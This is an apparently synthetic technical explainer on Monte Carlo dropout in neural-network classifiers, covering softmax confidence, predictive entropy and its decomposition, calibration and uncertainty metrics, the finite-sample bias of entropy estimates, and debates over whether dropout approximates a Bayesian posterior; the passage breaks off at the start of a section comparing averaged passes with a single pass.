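# Predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout as a training signal in deep networks

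## Confidence, entropy and dropout in a classifier

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. It also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. In medicine or driving, the confidence matters nearly as much as the class, because a doctor or a second sensor can take over when it is low. Monte Carlo dropout is a popular way to measure a classifier's uncertainty. It runs the same network several times on one input, with different units switched off at random each time, and averages the results. The entropy of the average measures how uncertain the prediction is. Most users compute this entropy after training, but some researchers also use it during training to change what the network learns.

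### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces K numbers, one for each class, called logits. They can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox, and gives one photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat", and the confidence is the largest probability, 0.67. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every logit by 2, to give 4, 2 and 0, raises the confidence to 0.87 while keeping the classes in the same order.

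Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is 0.41 with the first set of logits and 0.14 with the doubled set. If it shows a fox, the losses are 2.41 and 4.14. Cross-entropy is therefore low when the network is confident in the right class and high when it is confident in a wrong one.

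In theory, this should produce accurate probabilities, because the expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the real ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites this standard result, then compares LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

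Guo and colleagues explain that a large network comes to classify almost every training example correctly, and can then still reduce the loss by stretching the logits, as in the doubling above, because hardly any training examples remain on which stretching would increase the loss. The network still misclassifies some new images, and it does so with the same stretched logits. In one training run that they plotted, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting on cross-entropy. Greater depth and width, less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation (a rescaling of the signals inside the network) were all associated with less reliable confidence, although they do not claim to have shown a cause.

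Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models with heavy pretraining tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of web photographs. Corrupting the images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both older and newer models, which partly corrected the newer models' underconfidence. But after fine-tuning on medical images of skin, the same recent architectures returned to the usual pattern, in which confidence moves further from accuracy as the corruption gets worse.

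Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated cloud over satellite test scenes for classifiers built on 16 pretrained networks. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy dropped to 0.15 and the models stayed overconfident. A rule meant to withhold low-confidence predictions withheld almost no predictions.

### Entropy

Confidence takes account of the top class only. Shannon entropy uses the whole prediction:

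$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

where a class with probability 0 contributes 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For three classes:

| Prediction | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Hedged | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 |

Entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln K, here ln 3. Researchers often divide it by ln K so that the scale runs from 0 to 1 for any number of classes, which gives the hedged prediction a normalised entropy of 0.86. Two predictions with the same confidence can differ in entropy. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.69 nats, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04 nats.

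Unlike cross-entropy, which has a confusingly similar name, entropy doesn't require the true label. We can therefore compute it for a prediction on an unlabelled input, but a low value doesn't prove that the prediction is right. For example, doubling the logits of the cat photograph lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 without adding any information about the animal.

### Dropout, and two ways to run a network

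Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. A large network with little training data tends to fit accidents of the training set and do poorly on new data. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed omitting each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) with probability 0.5 on each presentation of a training example. A unit then cannot depend on particular other units to correct its mistakes, so it has to detect something that is useful in combination with many different sets of units. They first tested dropout on MNIST, which has 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The best published result for a plain network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers, with a cap on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random 20% of the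 pixels reduced it to about 110.

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure as training many networks at once. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ "thinned" networks, one for each choice of units to keep, and they all share weights. Each training example updates one of them, chosen at random.

A run with dropout switched on is a stochastic pass, and two such passes on the same input generally give different predictions. Training consists of stochastic passes. For testing, the original recipe was a single deterministic pass, with every unit present and the weights scaled down to compensate. Take a unit with output 2 that feeds the next unit through a weight of 3. At a dropout rate of 0.5 it contributes 6 half the time and 0 the other half, so 3 on average. With the weight halved to 1.5 it contributes 3 every time. In general the scaling factor is 1 minus the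 dropout rate. (The letter p is a trap here. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the probability of keeping a unit, whereas Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use it for the probability of dropping one.)

Scaling reproduces the average signal that arrives at the next unit, but generally not the average prediction of the whole network, because the layers above are not linear. Hinton and colleagues note that with a single hidden layer and a softmax output, the deterministic pass exactly equals the geometric mean of the predictions of all the thinned networks. Monte Carlo dropout takes the arithmetic mean, so its prediction can differ from the deterministic pass even in this case.

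Averaging many stochastic passes seems to choose the class about as well as one deterministic pass. Srivastava and colleagues needed to average about 50 stochastic passes on MNIST to match the error rate of one deterministic pass. Averaging more than 50 did slightly better, but the difference was well within one standard deviation. The deterministic pass therefore gives a good answer with little compute. It gives the same answer every time, so it does not show how much the thinned networks disagree. Monte Carlo dropout, which interprets dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, keeps dropout on after training to measure that disagreement.

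### Two kinds of uncertainty

Disagreement between passes matters because a prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A network trained only on chest X-rays of adults has little basis for reading a child's, and training it on a few thousand children's X-rays would remove much of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Shamsi, Asgharnezhad and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-aware Loss Function for Training Neural Networks with Calibrated Predictions*, name sensor noise and motion noise as sources of aleatoric uncertainty.

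Labels can be noisy too. *Objective evaluation of deep uncertainty predictions for COVID-19 detection* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that radiologists disagree with their colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. When an image is ambiguous, more images that are equally ambiguous will not settle its label, so a good classifier should express uncertainty.

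Predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction, responds to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and cannot distinguish them on its own. If one pass assigns high probability to "cat" and another to "dog", the average is split between the two classes, which points to epistemic uncertainty. The average is also split if every pass divides its probability between cat and dog in the same way, which points to aleatoric uncertainty.

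### From a reading to a training signal

Predictive entropy is usually computed after a network has been trained. A hospital might run T stochastic passes on each X-ray, average the predictions, and send the images with high entropy to a doctor. But entropy is also a smooth function of the class probabilities, and therefore of the network's weights, so gradient descent can raise or lower it, which lets it serve as a training signal. Shamsi and colleagues add the average entropy to the loss for every example. *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training* (EUAT; Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2024) lowers the entropy where the network is right and raises it where the network is wrong. A third approach uses the entropy to filter or weight the training targets instead of adding it to the loss as a separate term.

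Once a network has been trained to lower its predictive entropy, low entropy is no longer independent evidence of a better model, because the training may have reduced entropy without improving the model. The method therefore has to be judged by its scores on new data, and the scores in use measure rather different things.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

**Calibration.** A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

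$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 40 in a bin with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a predictor that outputs the base rate for every input can be calibrated. If 90% of patients are healthy, predicting "healthy" with confidence 0.9 for everyone gives an ECE of zero but is useless for deciding whom to examine again.

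ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Hekler and colleagues use 15 bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. In their 2024 tests, Mendes and colleagues derive both confidence and uncertainty from the normalised entropy, so their confidence may differ from the probability of the top class.

The substitution matters, as a related measure shows. *CLUE* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025), a later training method from the same group, also defines an uncertainty calibration error, which compares the entropy in each bin with the share of wrong predictions. A two-class network that always predicts 0.9 against 0.1 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Yet its normalised entropy is 0.47 and its error rate is 0.10, so its uncertainty calibration error is 0.37. Entropy rises with the probability of error in this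 case, but it is not itself a probability of error.

**Certain and uncertain.** A user who has to act on a prediction needs a threshold, with entropies above it marked "uncertain" and the rest "certain". Asgharnezhad and colleagues proposed the uncertainty confusion matrix, which crosses these marks with whether the prediction was right. Here it is for 100 invented predictions:

| | Marked certain | Marked uncertain |
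|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 (true certainty) | 10 (false uncertainty) |
| Wrong | 4 (false certainty) | 6 (true uncertainty) |

False certainty, where the model is wrong but certain, is the dangerous outcome. Uncertainty accuracy (uA) is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. In the example, it is (80 + 6) / 100 = 0.86.

The network is right 90 times out of 100, so marking every prediction certain gives a uA of 0.90, higher than the 0.86 for the original marks. The original marks are still far more useful, because only 4 of the 84 predictions marked certain are wrong (about 5%), compared with 6 of the 16 marked uncertain (about 38%). In general, marking everything certain gives a uA equal to the accuracy, and marking everything uncertain gives a uA equal to the error rate. A uA figure means little unless it is compared with the larger of these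 two.

The COVID-19 study had this problem. Its networks classified about 94% of chest X-rays correctly. At a threshold of 0.3, which Asgharnezhad and colleagues recommend as a good compromise, Monte Carlo dropout had a uA of only 71.2%, yet it flagged 83% of the wrong predictions. However, only about 12% of the predictions it flagged were wrong. The uA was highest at thresholds close to one, where the rule flags hardly anything.

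Comparisons between methods have the same problem. The table below lists four results from the 2024 tests by Mendes and colleagues, along with the score of the better lazy rule. DEUP, a rival method, trains a separate model to predict the classifier's error. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the noisy version adds random noise to the test images.

| Test set | Method | Error | uA | uA of the better lazy rule | uAUC |
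|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EUAT | 0.099 | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | DEUP | 0.094 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.563 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | EUAT | 0.489 | 0.754 | 0.511 | 0.796 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | DEUP | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.509 |

On clean images, DEUP has the higher uA, but both methods beat the lazy rule by only about one point. On noisy images, DEUP's uA equals its error rate to three decimal places, which is the score it would get by marking everything uncertain.

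The uAUC in the last column does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of wrong predictions flagged against the share of correct predictions flagged as the threshold varies over all values. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. DEUP's uAUC on clean CIFAR-10 is 0.563, close to chance, which is not apparent from its uA of 0.917.

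Suppose three correct predictions have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have entropies of 0.4 and 0.9. In five of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct prediction, the wrong one has the higher entropy, so the uAUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because the uAUC scores each network on its own mistakes, a worse classifier with many easily spotted errors can beat a better one whose few remaining errors are subtle. Comparing networks therefore requires their error rates as well.

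**Correlation and distance.** Two further measures use the size of the entropies as well as their order. The first is the Pearson correlation between the uncertainty and the model's errors, or residuals. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a correct one as 0, the five predictions above have a correlation of 0.60. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the entropies of the correct predictions and those of the wrong ones, which is the average shift needed to turn the first set of values into the second. Here it is 0.35, the same as the gap between the two averages, 0.30 and 0.65. The distance has no sign, so it would be the same if the correct predictions had the higher entropies. It also grows if a method spreads its entropies further apart without ranking them better.

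Methods can rank differently on these measures. On CIFAR-100, EUAT reached a uAUC of 0.891 against 0.831 for CALS, a competing method that adapts the weights of its loss penalties during training, but CALS had the larger Wasserstein distance (0.233 against 0.216) and the lower ECE (0.114 against 0.162). CLUE had the highest correlation with the residuals in all four of its main image tests, which Mendes and colleagues remark is expected because it trains the entropy to match the cross-entropy of each prediction. Its uAUC is more informative because the CLUE loss does not target it directly, and EUAT had a higher uAUC than CLUE on two of the four data sets.

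## How the entropy is estimated from repeated dropout passes

The scores above all need an entropy for each input. Ideally, it would come from the average prediction of every network that is plausible given the training data. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this in three steps, each of which loses some information. It replaces those networks with copies of a single network that each have some units randomly removed, runs T of the copies, and computes the entropy of their average prediction.

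### The average over plausible networks

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well, and they can disagree about a new input. Bayesian inference keeps all of them. It begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that each setting gives to the training labels. Rescaled to a total of 1, the product is the posterior p(ω | D), where ω stands for all the weights and D for the training data. The prediction for an input x is an average over the posterior:

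$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Suppose only two settings are plausible, with posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and they assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The weighted average probability of "cat" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Even this ideal average does not account for error from the discrepancy between the model and the world. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) distinguish this discrepancy from uncertainty within the model. If no setting of the weights can represent the real relation between an X-ray and a diagnosis, the posterior may concentrate on the weights that fit best, and the entropy will not reflect the remaining error.

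The larger obstacle is computation. A modern network has millions of weights, and nobody can evaluate the integral over all their combinations.

### From the posterior to dropout masks

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed replacing the posterior with a distribution that dropout already supplies. A mask is the choice of which units to keep in a pass. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so each mask turns the trained weights M into a different setting ω. Random masks with dropout rate r therefore define a distribution over settings, q(ω).

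Their argument uses variational inference, a technique that picks, from a family of manageable distributions, the one closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of ln(q/p), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Because the posterior is the likelihood times the prior, divided by a constant, the divergence splits into three terms:

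$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\ln p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}) + \text{constant}$$

The constant does not depend on q, so only the other two terms matter for training.

The sum over the N training examples contains an average over all masks, which still takes too much computation. Gal and Ghahramani estimate this average with one random mask per example. For a classifier, the estimate is −ln p for the true class on one stochastic pass, which is the ordinary cross-entropy under dropout. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, so gradient descent can use it.

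For the remaining term they take a Gaussian prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/l for each weight. The divergence from this prior is then approximately a constant plus (1 − r)l²/2 times the sum of the squared trained weights. Dividing everything by N gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\ln p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\omega_n) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{(1-r)\,l^2}{2N}$$

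with a similar penalty on the biases. This is the usual loss for a network with dropout and weight decay. Anyone who has trained such a network has already fitted q, intentionally or not, and can use it without changing the model.

The formula for λ also shows which prior a given weight decay implies. With 50,000 training examples, a dropout rate of 0.5 and l = 1, the matching weight decay is 0.000005. A weight decay of 0.0005 instead implies l = 10, a prior under which a typical weight is about 0.1 in size.

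The most obvious loss in this step is flexibility. A posterior can take almost any shape, but training can adjust only M, and the dropout masks determine the rest of q. The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because it penalises q heavily for covering weights that the posterior rules out and much less for ignoring weights that the posterior allows. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) notes that variational methods are known to underestimate the variance of predictions for this reason, but adds that this does not seem to be a real concern in practice.

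The derivation also assumes dropout before every layer of weights. A layer without dropout gets a single best estimate of its weights, according to the 2015 appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. At the time of Gal's thesis, most image networks had dropout only in their last few layers. Repeated passes through such a network can reveal uncertainty only about how to combine the features it extracts, not about the features themselves. According to the appendix, the uncertainty is also not calibrated, because its scale depends on the prior and on the network's activation functions.

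### From passes to entropy

With 2ⁿ possible masks for n units, running them all is out of the question, so Monte Carlo dropout draws T of them at random. If pass t gives class k the probability p_{t,k}, the mean prediction is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}$$

and the predictive entropy is H(p̄).

Increasing the number of passes T brings the mean prediction closer to the average over all dropout masks, but it doesn't remove any error caused by using the approximate posterior q in place of the true posterior.

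The table shows the probabilities that a hypothetical cat-or-dog classifier gives to "cat" in four passes on one photograph. The last column is the KL divergence of each pass's prediction from the mean prediction.

| Pass | Probability of "cat" | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from the mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.005 |
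| 4 | 0.15 | 0.423 | 0.534 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.405 | 0.243 |

The mean prediction is 0.65 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog". Its entropy, −0.65 ln 0.65 − 0.35 ln 0.35 = 0.647, is the predictive entropy. The expected entropy is the average of the four separate entropies, 0.405. The mutual information is the difference, which is 0.243 when computed from unrounded values. It also equals the average of the last column, which is why it measures how much the passes disagree.

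Now suppose that all four passes give "cat" a probability of 0.65. The mean prediction is the same, so the predictive entropy is again 0.647. But the expected entropy is now also 0.647, and the mutual information is zero. For the first photograph, about 38% of the predictive entropy comes from disagreement between passes. For the second, none of it does. In general,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

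Researchers usually treat expected entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Predictive entropy is the sum of these two measures, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty on its own.

Disagreement is greatest in an example of Gal's, where half the passes give "dog" a probability of 1 and half give 0. Predictive entropy and mutual information are then both at their maximum. (Gal puts that maximum at 0.5, but in nats the formulas give ln 2, or 0.693.)

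Mutual information is also the amount by which the true label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which weights are right, which explains its name. This makes it useful for active learning, in which a system chooses the examples for people to label. A label for the first photograph would be evidence against some of the thinned networks, while a label for the second would not favour any of them.

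With so few passes, the estimates depend heavily on individual masks. Pass 4 alone accounts for 55% of the mutual information in the table. Without it, the mutual information would be 0.078 instead of 0.243, and the predictive entropy would fall to 0.476.

### Why a small number of passes underestimates entropy

More passes reduce this random variation. With finite T, the estimated predictive entropy is also too low on average, but Gal notes that this bias shrinks as T grows.

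Let π_k be the average probability of class k over all masks, and let V_k be its variance from one pass to the next. The mean of T passes, p̄_k, equals π_k on average and has variance V_k/T. Since the second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, expanding the entropy around π gives

$$H(\bar p) \approx H(\pi) - \sum_k (1 + \ln \pi_k)(\bar p_k - \pi_k) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(\bar p_k - \pi_k)^2}{\pi_k}$$

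Averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the middle term vanishes, because errors above and below π_k cancel. The squared errors do not cancel, and their average is V_k/T. So

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\bar p)\bigr] \approx H(\pi) - \frac{1}{2T}\sum_k \frac{V_k}{\pi_k}$$

Because entropy is a concave function of the predicted probabilities, equal overestimates and underestimates of a probability lower the estimated entropy on average instead of cancelling out.

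If each pass gives one of the four probabilities in the table, all equally likely, the variance is 0.101 for both classes, and the sum of V/π is 0.101/0.65 + 0.101/0.35 = 0.445. The formula then predicts a shortfall of 0.22/T, or about 0.11 nats at T = 2, 0.022 at T = 10 and 0.002 at T = 100. The exact shortfall at T = 2, calculated from all sixteen possible pairs of passes, is 0.121 nats, so the approximation is reasonable even with two passes.

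At T = 1, the mean is the single pass itself, so the average estimate is the expected entropy, and the shortfall is exactly the mutual information, 0.243. The estimate therefore omits the disagreement between passes entirely. Similarly, a training loss that contains the entropy of one stochastic pass acts on the expected entropy but does not directly act on the disagreement.

The bias also varies across inputs. With two passes, the photograph on which every pass gives 0.65 has an estimated entropy of 0.647, which is unbiased, while the photograph with disagreeing passes gets 0.527 on average. Their true predictive entropies are equal, so using too few passes can make a system rank the inputs on which its passes disagree most as safer.

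The bias is proportionally larger for mutual information. The estimate of expected entropy is a plain average over passes and has no bias, so mutual information is underestimated by the same amount as predictive entropy. To the same order of approximation, its estimate averages (T − 1)/T of the true value, which is half at T = 2 and 90% at T = 10. Multiplying the estimate by T/(T − 1) removes most of the bias. In the example at T = 2, the corrected estimate averages 0.244, against a true value of 0.243.

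The approximation can fail when there are many classes. If each pass put all its probability on one class, T passes could cover at most T classes, so the estimated entropy could not exceed ln T. Ten passes would then give at most 2.30 nats, even on a problem with 1,000 classes, where the true value could reach 6.91 nats.

### Whether the dropout distribution is a posterior

A large number of dropout passes T makes the sampling bias negligible, but the estimate is still an average over q, the distribution over weights that dropout induces. Researchers disagree about whether q should be called an approximate posterior.

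A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. After seven heads in ten tosses, starting from a uniform prior, the standard deviation of a coin's probability of heads is about 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is about 0.014. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that dropout lacks this property. They consider a loss that averages over the training data and adds a fixed penalty on the weights. Repeating every example a thousand times does not change this loss, so training arrives at the same weights and the same distribution q, and dropout gives the same uncertainty as if each example had appeared once. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", but they think it exposes a real shortcoming, which is that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

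The lemma does not quite apply to Gal and Ghahramani's loss, because their weight decay is proportional to 1/N and so changes when the data set doubles. The problem still occurs, however, for example in a model with a single weight. Suppose y = 2x plus noise of variance 1, the inputs have a mean square of 1, and the dropout rate is fixed at 0.5. By Gal's formula for linear regression, the trained weight approaches 2 as data accumulate. Each pass then uses a weight of either 2 or 0, so the weight's standard deviation across passes stays close to 1 whether there are a hundred examples or a million. With a standard normal prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 at a hundred examples and 0.001 at a million.

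One weight with no backup is an extreme case. A wide network can spread its computation over many units, so that dropping any one of them changes the prediction little. Its predictions can then become stable even though the masks remain as random as before. Gal constructs a related example, a network whose first-layer weights have a fixed spread but whose later layers can turn that spread into any distribution of predictions. So the disagreement between passes can shrink even at a fixed dropout rate, but it isn't guaranteed to shrink by the right amount.

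A more direct reply is to let the dropout rate change. Gal proves that in linear regression, under mild conditions, the best rate goes to zero as the data grow without limit, and q collapses to a point as a posterior would. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, extend the idea to deep networks. They accept that a fixed rate represents uncertainty poorly, and they replace the on-off masks with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can learn the rate. On artificial data from a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. The rates moved in the right direction but stayed far from zero for such a simple function. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the learned rate falls more slowly in large models.

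Dropout did worse in a less controlled setting. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tracked the uncertainty of agents over 10,000 training episodes, averaged over 30 runs. The uncertainty should have fallen as the agents gained experience, but it fell reliably only with bootstrap-based methods, which train several networks on resampled versions of the data. With dropout, it sometimes rose. The dropout methods also did not consistently give higher uncertainty in an altered environment that the agents had not trained in.

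Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) raise a separate objection, about the KL divergence, in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*. They criticise a variant of dropout that multiplies signals by Gaussian noise instead of switching units off. Its prior on each weight w is proportional to 1/|w|, which integrates to infinity. They prove that the posterior generally does too, so q has no valid posterior distribution to approximate. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a proper prior to fix this. Ordinary dropout with a Gaussian prior does not have this problem.

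In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) analyse a problem with treating dropout as variational inference. The dropout masks put all the probability of the approximate posterior q on a finite set of weight settings, while a Gaussian prior gives any finite set zero probability, so the KL divergence between the two is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani knew of this problem and replaced each point with an extremely narrow Gaussian. As its width goes to zero, the divergence goes to infinity, but the part that grows does not depend on the trained weights and so does not affect training. Gal's thesis also suggests restricting the prior to the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent.

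Hron and colleagues prove that both repairs lead to the same limit once the growing constant is subtracted. This limit has the same gradients as Gal and Ghahramani's loss, so the training procedure can stay the same. But the repaired quantity is no longer a true divergence and does not bound the probability of the data as the standard variational objective does. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why users usually have to choose the prior's settings by validation error.

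Le Folgoc and colleagues call the dropout distribution "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a regression model with ten weights, which has only 1,024 possible dropout masks. None of the masks reproduced the true weights, so the dropout distribution gave the true model zero probability, whereas Gaussian approximations gave it a positive density. They also show that the dropout distribution's many peaks are an artefact, because they always lie at the trained weights and at copies of them with some entries set to zero, whatever the shape of the real posterior.

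The zero-probability objection is harsh, because it applies to any finite collection of networks, including a sample from the exact posterior. Predictive entropy only requires the average prediction to be accurate. The more serious objection is that the masks keep the same probabilities however well or badly they fit the data. In the example with two plausible networks, posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gave an average prediction of 0.78. If the same two networks came from equally likely masks, dropout would give 0.60. Training can partly compensate by adjusting the shared weights until most masks fit reasonably well.

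Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout is better understood as a change to the model, in which each weight gets an on-off switch with a fixed prior probability. Training finds a single best estimate of the weights and leaves the switch probabilities unchanged. The user sets the switch probability by hand, often to maximise accuracy. For example, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) presents Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation to the Bayesian prediction and uses a dropout rate of 12.5%, chosen because it gave the highest accuracy in a grid search. But the rate also affects how much the passes disagree, and the rate with the best accuracy need not produce the right amount of disagreement.

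One can also use the method without the Bayesian interpretation. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that averaging stochastic passes was already known as model averaging. On that view, the thinned networks are an ensemble with shared weights. The decomposition of predictive entropy still holds exactly, since it is an identity for any set of predictions, and so does the calculation of the bias. But the user loses a theoretical reason to trust the estimates. Mutual information becomes a measure of how sensitive a prediction is to missing units, and only tests can show whether it tracks epistemic uncertainty.

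*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) tries to give a different reason. It describes dropout as an implicit bootstrap, because removing units resembles removing some training examples, and uses this analogy to explain why dropout's uncertainty is "often well-calibrated". That claim is hard to reconcile with Gal and Ghahramani's own warning that the uncertainty is not calibrated. The reinforcement learning results also count against the analogy, since the real bootstrap's uncertainty fell with experience and dropout's did not reliably fall.

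### Whether the entropy terms separate the two kinds of uncertainty

The usual interpretation of expected entropy and mutual information depends on how this dispute is resolved. If q were the exact posterior of a correct model, expected entropy would be the uncertainty that remains on average once the weights are known, and mutual information would be the rest of the predictive entropy. With an approximate q, the two terms still add up to the predictive entropy, but they may not measure these two kinds of uncertainty.

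There is some evidence that the separation can work. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) split the uncertainty of Bayesian networks that represent noise with extra random variables, which helped find informative examples when the noise level varied across inputs. In the straight-line experiment by Gal and colleagues, the estimated noise approached its true standard deviation of 1 as the data grew, while the epistemic part declined. But both models represent noise explicitly, whereas a dropout classifier has to express it through the softmax probabilities of each pass.

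Errors in those probabilities can move uncertainty from one term to the other or remove it from both. An overfitted network may give 0.99 to one class on every pass for an image on which experts would be evenly divided, so the expected entropy is close to zero although the aleatoric uncertainty is high. A network trained only on adults' X-rays may give the same confident answer for a child's X-ray under every mask, so the mutual information is close to zero although the epistemic uncertainty is high.

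The two terms are also not independent. If the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" is −1 in one pass and +1 in another, the probabilities of "cat" are 0.27 and 0.73, and the mutual information is 0.111. Adding 4 to both differences, which makes them 3 and 5, leaves the passes equally far apart in logits, but the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.99, and the mutual information drops to 0.009. Stretching the logits, which overfitting tends to do, can therefore hide disagreement about an input as long as the passes still favour the same class. If they favour different classes, stretching increases the mutual information.

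## Whether averaged passes give better uncertainty than one pass

A training method that uses the entropy of averaged passes has to run each example through the network T times. The extra computation is justified only if the average gives information about a prediction's uncertainty that one deterministic pass does not. Much of the evidence usually offered for this comes from comparisons other than averaged passes against one deterministic pass.

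The direct test is to compare a trained network's averaged passes with its own deterministic pass, so that any difference comes from averaging. Some tests instead compare a network trained with dropout to one trained without it. This doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because dropout reduces overfitting and might improve the probabilities even in a single pass. Other papers compare Monte Carlo dropout with ensembles or other approximations to Bayesian inference. Even if Monte Carlo dropout does better, a plain softmax output from a single pass might have done just as well.

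### What averaging can change

The one guarantee of averaging is that the cross-entropy of the mean prediction is never higher than the average cross-entropy of the separate passes, because −ln p is convex. The four passes in the earlier table gave "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15. If the animal is a cat, the mean prediction has a loss of 0.43, while the passes have an average loss of 0.64. If it is a dog, the losses are 1.05 and 1.59.

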